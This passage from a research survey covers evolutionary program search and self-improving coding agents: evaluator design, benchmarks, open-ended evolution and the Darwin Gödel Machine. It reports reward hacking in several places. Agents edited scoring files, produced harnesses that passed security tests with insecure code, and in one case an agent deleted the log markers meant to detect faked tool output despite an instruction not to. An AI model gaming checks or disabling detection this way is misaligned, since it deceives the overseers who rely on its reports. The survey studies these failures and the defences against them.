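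A contract can also include mathematical limits. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used coding agents to pack 26 circles into a unit square. The score was the sum of the circles' radii, and some programs scored more than 10 billion. The circles' areas cannot add up to more than 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers rejected scores above 3, which removed the absurd results. A false score of 2.7 would still have passed, so the evaluator must also check for overlapping circles.

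Contracts are cheap and reliable against the faults that they cover, but their authors have to think of those faults first.

The second defence is to prevent candidates from changing the evaluator. Yu and colleagues run each candidate in an isolated container without network access and restore the scoring files before every evaluation. When they removed these protections as a test, the agent went straight to the scoring file, and the run reported 100% on every measure. These protections would also have saved the deleted answer files described in the Lehman collection. Written instructions are a poor substitute, as the comments in the cache program showed.

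Locking the evaluator does not correct flaws in it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, yet Bäuerle and colleagues found that reward hacking was common. Yu and colleagues had all their protections in place when one run scored 100% for both function and security on its 30 tasks. In that run, the model that edited the harness could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not reduce the share of working code. The code that the harness produced passed the security tests, but Yu and colleagues inspected it and found that it was not secure.

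### How much held-out tests catch

Held-out tests are the usual remedy for programs that fit the fitness cases too closely, but the evidence for them is mixed. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten randomly chosen tests per problem from the agents. On the 145 problems with sound tests, seven of Claude Code's solutions passed all the visible tests without properly solving the problem. Most of the seven were rules of thumb that happened to give the right answers. The hidden tests exposed four of them, but also failed two legitimate solutions. Language models used as judges were so much more accurate that the hidden tests added little.

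In Yu and colleagues' experiments, held-out tests were much more informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, raised security by 20 points on the tasks used for selection but had no gain on tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. One of its harnesses treated every bug as the same memory error in the same kind of text-decoding code. Yu and colleagues' own system gained 36.6 points on the selection tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones.

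The difference probably comes from how each group chose its held-out cases. Tests drawn at random from the same collection leave out the same kinds of input, so a rule of thumb that passes the visible tests will often pass the hidden ones too. Tasks with new types of crash are more likely to expose such a rule. Designers should therefore hold out whole categories of input as well as random cases.

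Even well-chosen test cases cannot catch an exploit that works on every input. The cache policy that kept everything would also have scored well on new texts, and a list with a false length would be just as misleading on a new problem.

### Independent review

A reviewer who reads the code can catch such exploits. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, a second agent examines each candidate after scoring, and any program it flags as cheating cannot become a parent. The table shows their results for the 26-circle problem with and without a database of past attempts the agents could consult. "Best valid score" excludes scores above 3.

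| Model and setting | Share flagged as cheating | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no database | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with database | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, no database | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, with database | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid score in these figures did not improve. Review used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced fewer candidates. Each setting had only two runs, and nobody checked how often the reviewer was right.

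They also conclude that more capable models cheat more. The smaller model did the reviewing, so it might have overlooked its own cheats, but its runs without review produced no impossible scores either. But they compared only two models on one problem. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, though they caution that those models may have had less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems.

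The best evidence on reviewers' accuracy also comes from Gabor and colleagues. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution. But the set contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or rule-of-thumb solutions. People mainly examined submissions that an automatic check had flagged, so they may have missed other cases.

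Reviewers may also do worse in an evolutionary search than in *EvilGenie*, where each agent submits one solution and the process ends. In one of the circle-packing settings, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates per run. If a run produces 92 cheats and the reviewer misses 5% of them, four or five remain in the search. If even one of those has a score in the billions, the search could select it as a parent many times.

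Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a change to a harness fits only the search tasks. They show the model the change and a short diagnosis, but not the actual failures. They explain that a judge that sees the failures can find a plausible reason for almost any change and ends up accepting everything.

Bäuerle and colleagues' interface includes an agent that checks each new experiment for known loopholes before the search starts. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the runs. The mathematicians therefore often began with short trial runs and looked at plots of the best constructions, which most of them found easier to judge than a thousand lines of code. When a result was a cheat, they changed the evaluator and started again before committing to runs lasting several days.

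## Judging which problems the search can solve

A sound evaluator gives a perfect score only to programs that work, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find one. A run may fail because it tests too few programs, which more computing can fix. It may also fail because the scores don't guide the search towards a solution, in which case more computing usually doesn't help. Some small experiments can help tell these cases apart before a long run.

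### Cheap experiments before a long run

The designer can start with small versions of the problem and see how fast the number of tests grows. On even parity, for example, Koza's standard method needed nearly eleven times as many tests for six inputs as for five. If each further input had the same effect, ten inputs would take almost a trillion tests. With automatically defined functions, the sixth input only tripled the number of tests, and the same extrapolation gives about 95 million for ten inputs. Two sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but a 10,000-fold difference is a good reason to change the representation before renting more computers.

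Scoring a few thousand random programs also helps in judging a problem. If nearly all of them get the same score, selection in the first generation has almost no differences to act on.

For a practice problem with a known answer, the designer can write a solution by hand and score every program that is one mutation away from it. If those programs do no better than random ones, the search can find the solution only by chance. This happens with even parity when programs are built only from EQ. Writing a solution by hand also proves that the primitive set is sufficient.

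### Two sets of programming exercises

Two benchmark suites provide the best record of how well genetic programming solves ordinary programming problems. Helmuth and Spector's *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015) contains 29 exercises for beginners, such as finding the median of three numbers or translating a sentence into pig Latin. A program counts as a solution only if it gets every training case right, usually 100 to 200, and every case in a hidden set, usually ten times as large.

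The tests of PushGP, which evolves programs in the Push language, used 100 runs per problem. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted up to 300 generations. The budget for each run was 5 to 60 million executions, where running one program on one case counts as one execution. With 200 cases, 60 million executions are enough to test only 300,000 programs.

By 2021, PushGP had become so good at many of these problems that they were no longer useful for measuring further progress. In *PSB2*, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) therefore collected 25 harder problems from coding websites and college homework.

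| | 2015 suite | 2021 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29 | 25 |
| Executions per run | 5–60 million | 60 million |
| Solved in the first experiments | 22 | 13 |
| Average successes in 100 runs | 20 | 10 |
| Solved at least once by 2025 | 26 | 19 |

PushGP solved the 22 problems in the first column with lexicase selection, but only 13 with tournament selection. Even with lexicase, it succeeded in fewer than 10 of 100 runs on 12 of the 22. The numbers in the second column are lower partly because Helmuth and Kelly left out any problem that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs.

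Three problems in the 2015 suite were not solved by any genetic programming system covered in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), a survey of research that used the suite. One is to count the steps in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and multiplies odd ones by 3 before adding 1. Another is to approximate π/4 with a product of *n* fractions. The third is to report the word lengths and average sentence length in a file. A hill climber did solve the Collatz problem. The six unsolved problems in the 2021 suite include scoring a game of bowling, applying discounts to a shopping list and calculating the distance between two points.

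A competent programmer could solve all of these easily. Helmuth and Spector attribute most of the failures to programs that need many separate steps, or to deceptive scores, where improvements don't lead towards a correct program. Another unsolved problem, Spin Words, shows how a score can mislead. The program must reverse every word of five or more letters, so "the quick fox" becomes "the kciuq fox". The error is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output. Returning the text unchanged has an error of 4, while reversing all of it gives "xof kciuq eht", with an error of 6. The second program can already reverse text, which a solution needs to do, but on this case it scores worse than the program that changes nothing.

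The length of the shortest known solution is a rough guide to difficulty. The three problems that PushGP solved most often in the 2021 suite have solutions of nine or ten instructions. Only two runs solved the problem of making change with American coins, and the shortest solution PushGP found for it has 33 instructions. But only four runs solved a problem about melting snow, even though it has a solution of 11 instructions.

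A method that fails in every run may still be able to solve the problem. One that succeeds in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. PushGP failed in all 100 of Helmuth and Kelly's runs on Cut Vector, which asks for the most even split of a list, but a later version solved it once in 100 runs.

### Comparisons with language models

The first comparison of genetic programming with a language model gave roughly even results. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave GitHub Copilot the English description of each problem and allowed it ten alternatives if its first suggestion failed. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 older problems and 15 of the 25 newer ones, while the best-performing kinds of genetic programming had solved 25 and 17. The count favoured genetic programming, which was credited with a problem if a single run in any published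 paper had solved it. Copilot answered in seconds, whereas a PushGP run on the newer suite could take from eight hours to more than two days.

Copilot may have seen some of the answers in training. When Sobania and colleagues typed "Given a number of cents", it completed the description of a coin problem and wrote a function for it. But it also followed their changes to another problem correctly, so it was not just repeating stored solutions.

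In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), Hernandez, Saini and colleagues pointed out that Copilot and genetic programming had received different information. They ran PushGP and GPT-4o 100 times on each of the 25 newer problems and varied the information they gave GPT-4o.

| System | Information supplied | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 200 examples | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 200 examples | 15 |
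| GPT-4o | English description | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 18 |

Together the two systems solved 23 problems. When given both kinds of information, GPT-4o was usually much more reliable than PushGP, with a significantly higher success rate on ten of the twelve problems that both solved. PushGP solved five problems that GPT-4o did not, but on four of them it succeeded in only one to three runs.

Some of GPT-4o's failures seem more likely to come from the format of the prompts or the exact-match scoring than from the difficulty of the problems. It never calculated the distance between two points correctly, though Copilot had done so in 2021. When given only the description, it also failed every time to check the length of a tweet, which Copilot had done on its first attempt. GPT-4o also had to answer in a single reply without running its code, while a PushGP run could test up to 1.2 million programs.

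The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. An agent that can speed up NVIDIA's hand-optimised attention code is unlikely to fail at homework exercises. A language model is now the obvious first choice for any program that somebody can describe in English, and Hernandez and colleagues already gave that advice for GPT-4o. The two approaches are also merging. The system in *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) has language models write and debug programs, then uses the training cases of the 2021 suite to rank and select them.

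The case for classical genetic programming is stronger when people have examples but can't describe the rule behind them. The main instance is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. Formulas are short, a computer can test them very quickly, and those with small errors earn partial credit. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes genetic programming with lexicase selection as state of the art for symbolic regression. But in a small test by Peng and colleagues, the conventional system PySR did far worse than language-model agents, so we can no longer assume that the older methods have an advantage even on this problem. Their low cost is still a good reason to try them first.

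### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) had a more ambitious target than homework exercises. In *AutoML-Zero*, they tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had three parts: Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer for one example, and Learn changed the memory after receiving the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations, all typically learned by the end of high school. These included vector and matrix operations but no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning methods.

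Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were by generating random ones. They made the task easy by allowing only the necessary operations and making each part of the program the same length as in a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in ten million could learn a linear rule as well as ordinary gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer.

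They then used data labelled by small neural networks with random weights. Random search found no solution. When the data came from one network, evolution found a program that contained that network's weights as constants. With 100 different networks, constants could no longer work, and evolution found a 14-instruction program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the derivatives in a neural network. The result is impressive, but the search could use only operations that appear in such networks, and the lengths were still fixed.

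The main experiments removed these restrictions. The task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny images, each of which Real and colleagues reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. They used 10,000 processes, and a processor core could handle 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so a typical five-day run could handle at most about 43 trillion programs.

In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects that the search had not used. On full-size images, the best algorithm classified 84.1% correctly, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a linear method. The best algorithm added noise to its inputs, rescaled its derivatives and combined the weights from different stages of training, all of which resemble techniques researchers already used.

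The search also adapted to its task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorising. None of 30 runs did so with 800 examples. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

The designers contributed a lot to these results. They divided each program into three parts and supplied the loop that alternates Predict and Learn, so evolution didn't have to discover that an algorithm should learn from its mistakes. Recognising programs that behaved identically made the search four times as fast, and abandoning poor programs early sped it up by a further factor of five. People also had to tidy the winning code and separate its constants before they could tune it for new tasks.

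The researchers' design choices in AutoML-Zero also limited what the search could find. Programs could not contain loops or call functions, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. They also could not express convolution, a basic operation in image recognition. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that evolution can assemble a dozen or so simple instructions into a known learning method within a well-chosen framework, but much weaker evidence that evolution could discover the framework.

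### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation. They proved that all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

For example, if candidates A, B and C can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. If A scores 1, four remain, and B and C each score 1 in two of them. Testing A therefore gives no reason to try B before C, even if B is a slightly altered copy of A.

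So no search method is best for every problem, and a method has an advantage only when it suits the problem. Evolution may still do better than random search on problems people care about, because a useful program and its altered copies often have similar scores, whereas nearly all the score assignments in the average have no pattern.

The theorems' assumption also fails for programs. The programs *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* always behave the same, so no fitness function based on behaviour can give them different scores. Many of the score assignments in the theorems' average are therefore impossible, and a method that recognises equivalent programs, as AutoML-Zero did, has an advantage.

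### Parity and the limits of a total score

Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability sets a more specific limit by identifying functions that evolution cannot find efficiently. In its basic form, the target is an unknown function *f* that returns 1 or −1. The performance of a candidate *r* is the average of *r*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over the possible inputs. A perfect candidate scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. In each generation, the process uses a sample of inputs to estimate the performance of a limited number of mutants. It picks a mutant that is clearly better than the current candidate, or a roughly equal one if none is clearly better.

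A class of functions is evolvable if this process can get close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with high probability. The number of generations, mutants and samples must also grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs and the required accuracy. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the formal definition.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned from correlational statistical queries. A learner of this kind proposes a function *φ* and receives the average of *φ*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), within a small error, but no individual examples. One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive, since a fitness score is an average of this kind. For the other direction, *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that any such learner can be turned into an evolutionary algorithm. That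 algorithm may need specially designed mutations, so ordinary mutation might not work. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change over time.

Parity with an unknown set of relevant inputs is the standard example of a class that cannot evolve. Suppose the target is the parity of inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate computes the parity of inputs 1 and 2. The two agree whenever input 3 is 0 and disagree whenever it is 1, so the candidate is right in four of the eight cases and scores 0. Any two different parity functions agree in exactly half the cases, so every wrong parity function scores 0, however many of the relevant inputs it includes.

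Other kinds of candidate are not much more informative. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ parity targets. If we score one candidate against each of them, the squares of the scores add up to at most 1, so its score can be 0.01 or more away from 0 for at most 10,000 targets. If the estimates are accurate only to 0.01, a score near 0 rules out at most those 10,000. With 50 inputs there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ targets, so eliminating all the wrong ones could take more than 100 billion tests. With 100 inputs, it could take more than 10²⁶. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) gives the general result that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from statistical queries, so parity is not evolvable.

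However, parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives a linear equation about which inputs matter, and with 50 inputs, somewhat more than 50 random examples are usually enough to solve the equations. Averaging the examples into one score loses the separate equations needed to do this.

Koza's success with even parity for five inputs is consistent with this result, because it involved one fixed target with only 32 cases. The theorem concerns a whole class of targets and how the search effort grows with the number of inputs. It also assumes that selection uses only a total score. Lexicase selection uses the result of each case, and a language model can take the cases themselves as input, so the limit doesn't directly apply to either.

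### Changes that never reach the output

Deep programs can be hard to improve even when the target is easy, because a change far from the output may have no effect. Langdon's *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) explains this as a loss of information. A deterministic function cannot return more information than it receives, and many return less. AND, for example, returns 0 for three of its four inputs, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the three.

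These losses compound with depth. Suppose a tree consists of AND and OR functions, and the other input to each function is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A change passes through an AND only if the other input is 1, and through an OR only if the other input is 0, so on average half the changes stop at each level. A change 20 levels below the output would reach it on about one fitness case in a million. With 64 cases, at most about one such change in 16,000 would affect the output on any of them. The other children would have the same fitness as their parents, so selection would have no difference to act on.

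Sometimes the loss is complete, and Langdon found large evolved trees in which whole branches always returned the same value, whatever their inputs. His crossover results are consistent with this. He calls the parent that supplies the top of the child's tree the mother, and 90% of the mothers of unsuccessful children were smaller than average, apparently because harmful changes were more likely to reach the output in small trees.

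The amount lost depends on the functions. XOR, for example, passes on every change to one input if the other stays the same. A long program also need not be deep, since many of its parts can affect the output directly. Langdon's finding is a reason to avoid deep nesting, but it isn't evidence that evolution can't produce long programs. It also suggests why people can build large programs more easily than evolution can, since programmers can test each part separately, without needing its effect to reach the final output.

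### Recognising a stalled run

A best score that stays flat for many generations can have several causes. The designer can often tell which one is responsible by recording each program's outputs as well as its score.

| What the records show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every program has had the same score since the start | All-or-nothing scoring | Partial credit, additional measures of error, easier cases first |
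| Scores rose, but most programs now give the same outputs | Lost variety | Weaker selection, lexicase selection, islands, new random programs |
| Most children give exactly the same outputs as their parents | Changes don't reach the output | Shallower programs, subroutines, scores for intermediate results |
| Programs pass the training cases but fail hidden ones | Cases that are too easy to pass by accident | More varied cases, more detailed outputs |

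One problem in the 2015 suite asks for a program that prints a text with a fixed number of words per line. PushGP found no solutions when the only measure of error was the number of character edits. When Helmuth and Spector also measured errors in the number of lines and the number of words per line, it succeeded in 8 of 100 runs. Later improvements to PushGP raised that to 91.

Right-or-wrong scoring causes trouble even when a run seems to succeed. Five problems in that suite scored each case this way, and each produced at least ten programs that passed the training cases but failed the hidden ones. In one, the program had to decide whether one word contains all the letters of another, and none of the 14 programs that passed the training cases passed the hidden ones. Helmuth and Kelly kept only one problem with a true-or-false answer in their own suite.

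Counting different sets of outputs detects lost variety better than counting different programs, because neutral changes can make near-copies look distinct. Designers can also vary the task. In AutoML-Zero, some processes searched on images of handwritten digits and others on photographs of objects, and exchanging programs between them improved the results.

If separate runs stall in different places, restarting may be enough. When 5% of runs succeed, 90 independent runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution. When 1% succeed, the same chance requires 459 runs. Restarting is much less useful if every run stalls at the same point, as can happen when the score is deceptive. Stronger selection then makes success less likely, because it removes the programs that would have led to a solution. The designer needs either a different score or a search that keeps programs for reasons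 other than their score.

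## Keeping the search inventive: open-ended evolution

An open-ended search keeps producing new and increasingly complex results instead of stopping at a fixed target. The usual example is biological evolution, which has never settled on a best organism. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to write computer programs that do something similar. Several attempts produced surprising results and then levelled off, and it is still unclear why.

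### A maze with a misleading score

A fixed fitness function hinders invention in two ways. Once a program has a perfect score, selection stops favouring anything new. Before then, the score may be deceptive, as in the Spin Words problem.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated the second problem in 2011 with a simulated robot in a maze. A small evolved neural network steered the robot, and the network's fitness was higher the closer the robot stopped to the exit. The maze had dead ends that were close to the exit but separated from it by a wall. Robots that drove into them scored well, but the route to the exit first led away from it.

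Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit. It rewarded a robot for stopping far from where other robots had stopped:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ)/*k*

Here the *d*s are the distances to the *k* nearest stopping points, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. If *k* is 3 and the nearest points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, another robot that stops there gets a novelty score near zero, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search that rewarded getting closer to the exit.

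Novelty search isn't open-ended in itself. A closed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can stop. When Lehman and Stanley removed a maze's outer wall, the method lost most of its advantage, because robots could keep earning novelty indefinitely by driving into empty space. They had also chosen to measure novelty by where a robot stopped, which helps when the task is to reach a place.

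### Definitions that disagree

Endless wandering is new in a sense, but few people would call it inventive. A definition of open-endedness has to exclude it somehow.

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a statistical test for open-ended evolution. It gives each component of a population, such as a gene or a type of program, an activity counter that keeps rising while the component survives. Some components survive by luck, so the test compares the run with a "neutral shadow", a copy with the same numbers of births and deaths in which chance decides which components they affect. If nothing in the shadow lasts 40 generations, a component that lasts 500 in the real run was probably useful. A system has unbounded activity if useful components keep arriving and total activity keeps growing. In 1998, Bedau, Snyder and Packard found this pattern in the fossil record but not in two artificial-life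 programs. Alastair Channon later reported that his own program, Geb, passed the test.

These activity statistics need no human judge, but they measure how long components last, not how complex or interesting they are. The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a component.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put an observer into the definition. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be programs, designs or strategies. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts artifact number *T*, and the expected error is *E*(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

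- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *E*(*t*, *T*′) > *E*(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *E*(*t*′, *T*) < *E*(*t*, *T*).

Suppose an observer who has seen ten programs predicts the 20th with an error of 4 and the 40th with an error of 7. The later program is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the error for the 40th falls to 3 once the observer has seen 30 programs, the series is also learnable, at least so far.

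A television that shows random noise fails the first condition. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a series of aircraft designs is novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, novel and learnable to an engineering student, and comprehensible but not novel to an alien who already knows everything about aircraft. The answer can also change with time. AdA, an agent that trains on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, stops producing much novelty after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

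AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended by this definition, because its strategies kept surprising experts, who could still learn from them. But AlphaGo had a single fixed aim, to win at Go, so anyone who thinks open-ended search must have no fixed objective would reject the example. Lisa Soros and Stanley set different conditions in 2014, including that individuals must meet some minimum standard to reproduce and that evolution must create new ways of meeting it.

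Many experiments measure variety instead, because it is easier. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, filled a grid with cells, each controlled by its own tiny neural network, which could spread only by copying itself with mutations. One of their measures is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

*H* = −(Σ *p* log *p*)/log *n*

where *p* is the share of cells of each type and *n* is the number of possible types. With six equally common types, *H* is 1. If one type makes up 95% of the cells and the other five 1% each, *H* is about 0.16. Jain and colleagues found that settings with more variety in the cells' states had less variety in their networks, and the reverse. Another measure stayed near its maximum even when a single type had taken over. A claim that a system "stays diverse" therefore means little without the measure behind it, and a diverse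 system may still not be producing anything new.

### Worlds where programs copy themselves

Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) had no fitness function. Ray put a machine-code program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into a shared block of memory. Random errors altered the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mainly the oldest first. Fast-copying programs became common without anyone choosing them.

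Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost the copying routine, so they survived as parasites by running a neighbouring program's routine. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites by taking over their processor time. Ray had not designed any of these strategies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra as one of the first environments of its kind.

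Tierra also meets Soros and Stanley's condition for a while, because each new type of program gave others a new way to survive. But these were all ways of getting copied. The memory held nothing else to use, and shorter programs had an advantage, so evolution eventually produced a self-copying program of just 22 instructions. Later changes were mostly variations on existing strategies.

Avida gave each program private memory and added tasks besides copying itself. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how a complex function evolves. Programs received extra processor time for calculating any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, along with instructions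 for moving values around.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one they stopped rewarding. Some mutations on the way to EQU initially made programs worse, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

This is a much stronger test of graded rewards than Cramer's early experiment with multiplication, in which the target was easy to reach anyway. It also shows that Avida's progress came from a list of nine rewards written by people. After EQU, the last function on the list, evolution could still make programs faster, but the environment rewarded no tenth function, and the programs could not add one to the list.

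### Tasks that evolve along with the agents

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates its own tasks. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses, starting from one flat course. The system regularly alters existing courses by adding or enlarging gaps, stumps and rough ground. It keeps a new course only if it is neither trivial nor impossible for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. Each walker trains on its own course. The system also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

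These transfers matter because the best preparation for a course is sometimes a different kind of course. Walkers failed on POET's hardest courses when they trained on them from scratch, and also when they trained on a series of courses leading straight from flat ground to the target. A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

But POET described every course with a handful of numbers, such as the width of a gap and the height of a stump. Once it had explored the combinations that a walker of that size could physically cross, any new course was either impossible or much like an earlier one. A 2020 version, Enhanced POET, used small networks that could generate ground of almost any shape. The researchers compared the two versions by counting the new courses that each had both created and solved. The original's count levelled off, while the enhanced version's was still rising at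 the end of the run.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea, keeping stepping stones, to agents that write software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, once it had proved that the change would be useful. *Goedel Machines* presents such rewrites as optimal within the limits of what can be proved. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change instead.

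The search starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The language model never changes. Only the code around it evolves, in a repeated cycle:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
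2. The parent analyses logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The system tries the child on ten programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get up to 200.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selecting the best of many agents on only 50 tasks probably inflated the 38.0% score.

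Some of the gain came from easy improvements. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and evolution added tools for viewing particular lines and replacing a single passage. Later agents also tried each task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors, at cycles 4 and 56, did worse than their parents.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

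| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row shows the clearest result. If the search can't go back, one bad edit damages everything that follows. The advantage of sometimes choosing weaker parents is less certain, since the first two rows differ by only four tasks on Polyglot. The figures have no error bars, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

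The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent evolved for Polyglot gained little more than a percentage point with either of the two other models tested on that benchmark. Yu and colleagues also found no gain on unfamiliar types of crash, which suggests that the improvements can be narrow.

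In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead wanted agents that didn't imitate tool use. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, such as a list of passing tests. To detect this, they inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers then turned up in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 on this test.

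One agent reached 1.67 with honest changes, such as removing invented tool output from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could no longer copy the markers, so the check found nothing, although the model still invented tool output. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But this did not prevent the cheating here, because the markers were in code that the agents could edit.

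The Darwin Gödel Machine is open-ended in how it chooses parents, but not in its objective. Both benchmarks are fixed and have a maximum score of 100%. People wrote the selection procedure, and the agents cannot change it.

### The successors

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and what information it uses to edit them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises, judges an agent by its descendants as well as its own score. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks but its children solve only 10 of 40, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its children solve 24 of 40. A scores higher, but B's family has solved 33 of 60 tasks and A's only 22, so B is the more promising parent. The system chooses parents at random, but favours successful families and gives those with few tests more of a chance.

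*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method of choosing parents but changes the evidence used to make edits. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. This one can also show it attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on five features of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. A guess has a one-in-five chance of picking the faulty one. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those features, the chance rises to one in two.

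Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons help in a simplified model, but they assume that the comparisons are informative. They also set the size of the advantage by hand in their simulations. The benchmark results are therefore more important evidence. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. Moving the evolved code to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave 96.9%.

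It would be a mistake to treat these figures as steady progress in evolutionary search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) sets the systems' SWE-bench scores side by side, and neither the models nor the tasks match:

| System | Best SWE-bench score | Tasks and model |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | Staged subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 60 tasks, a different model |
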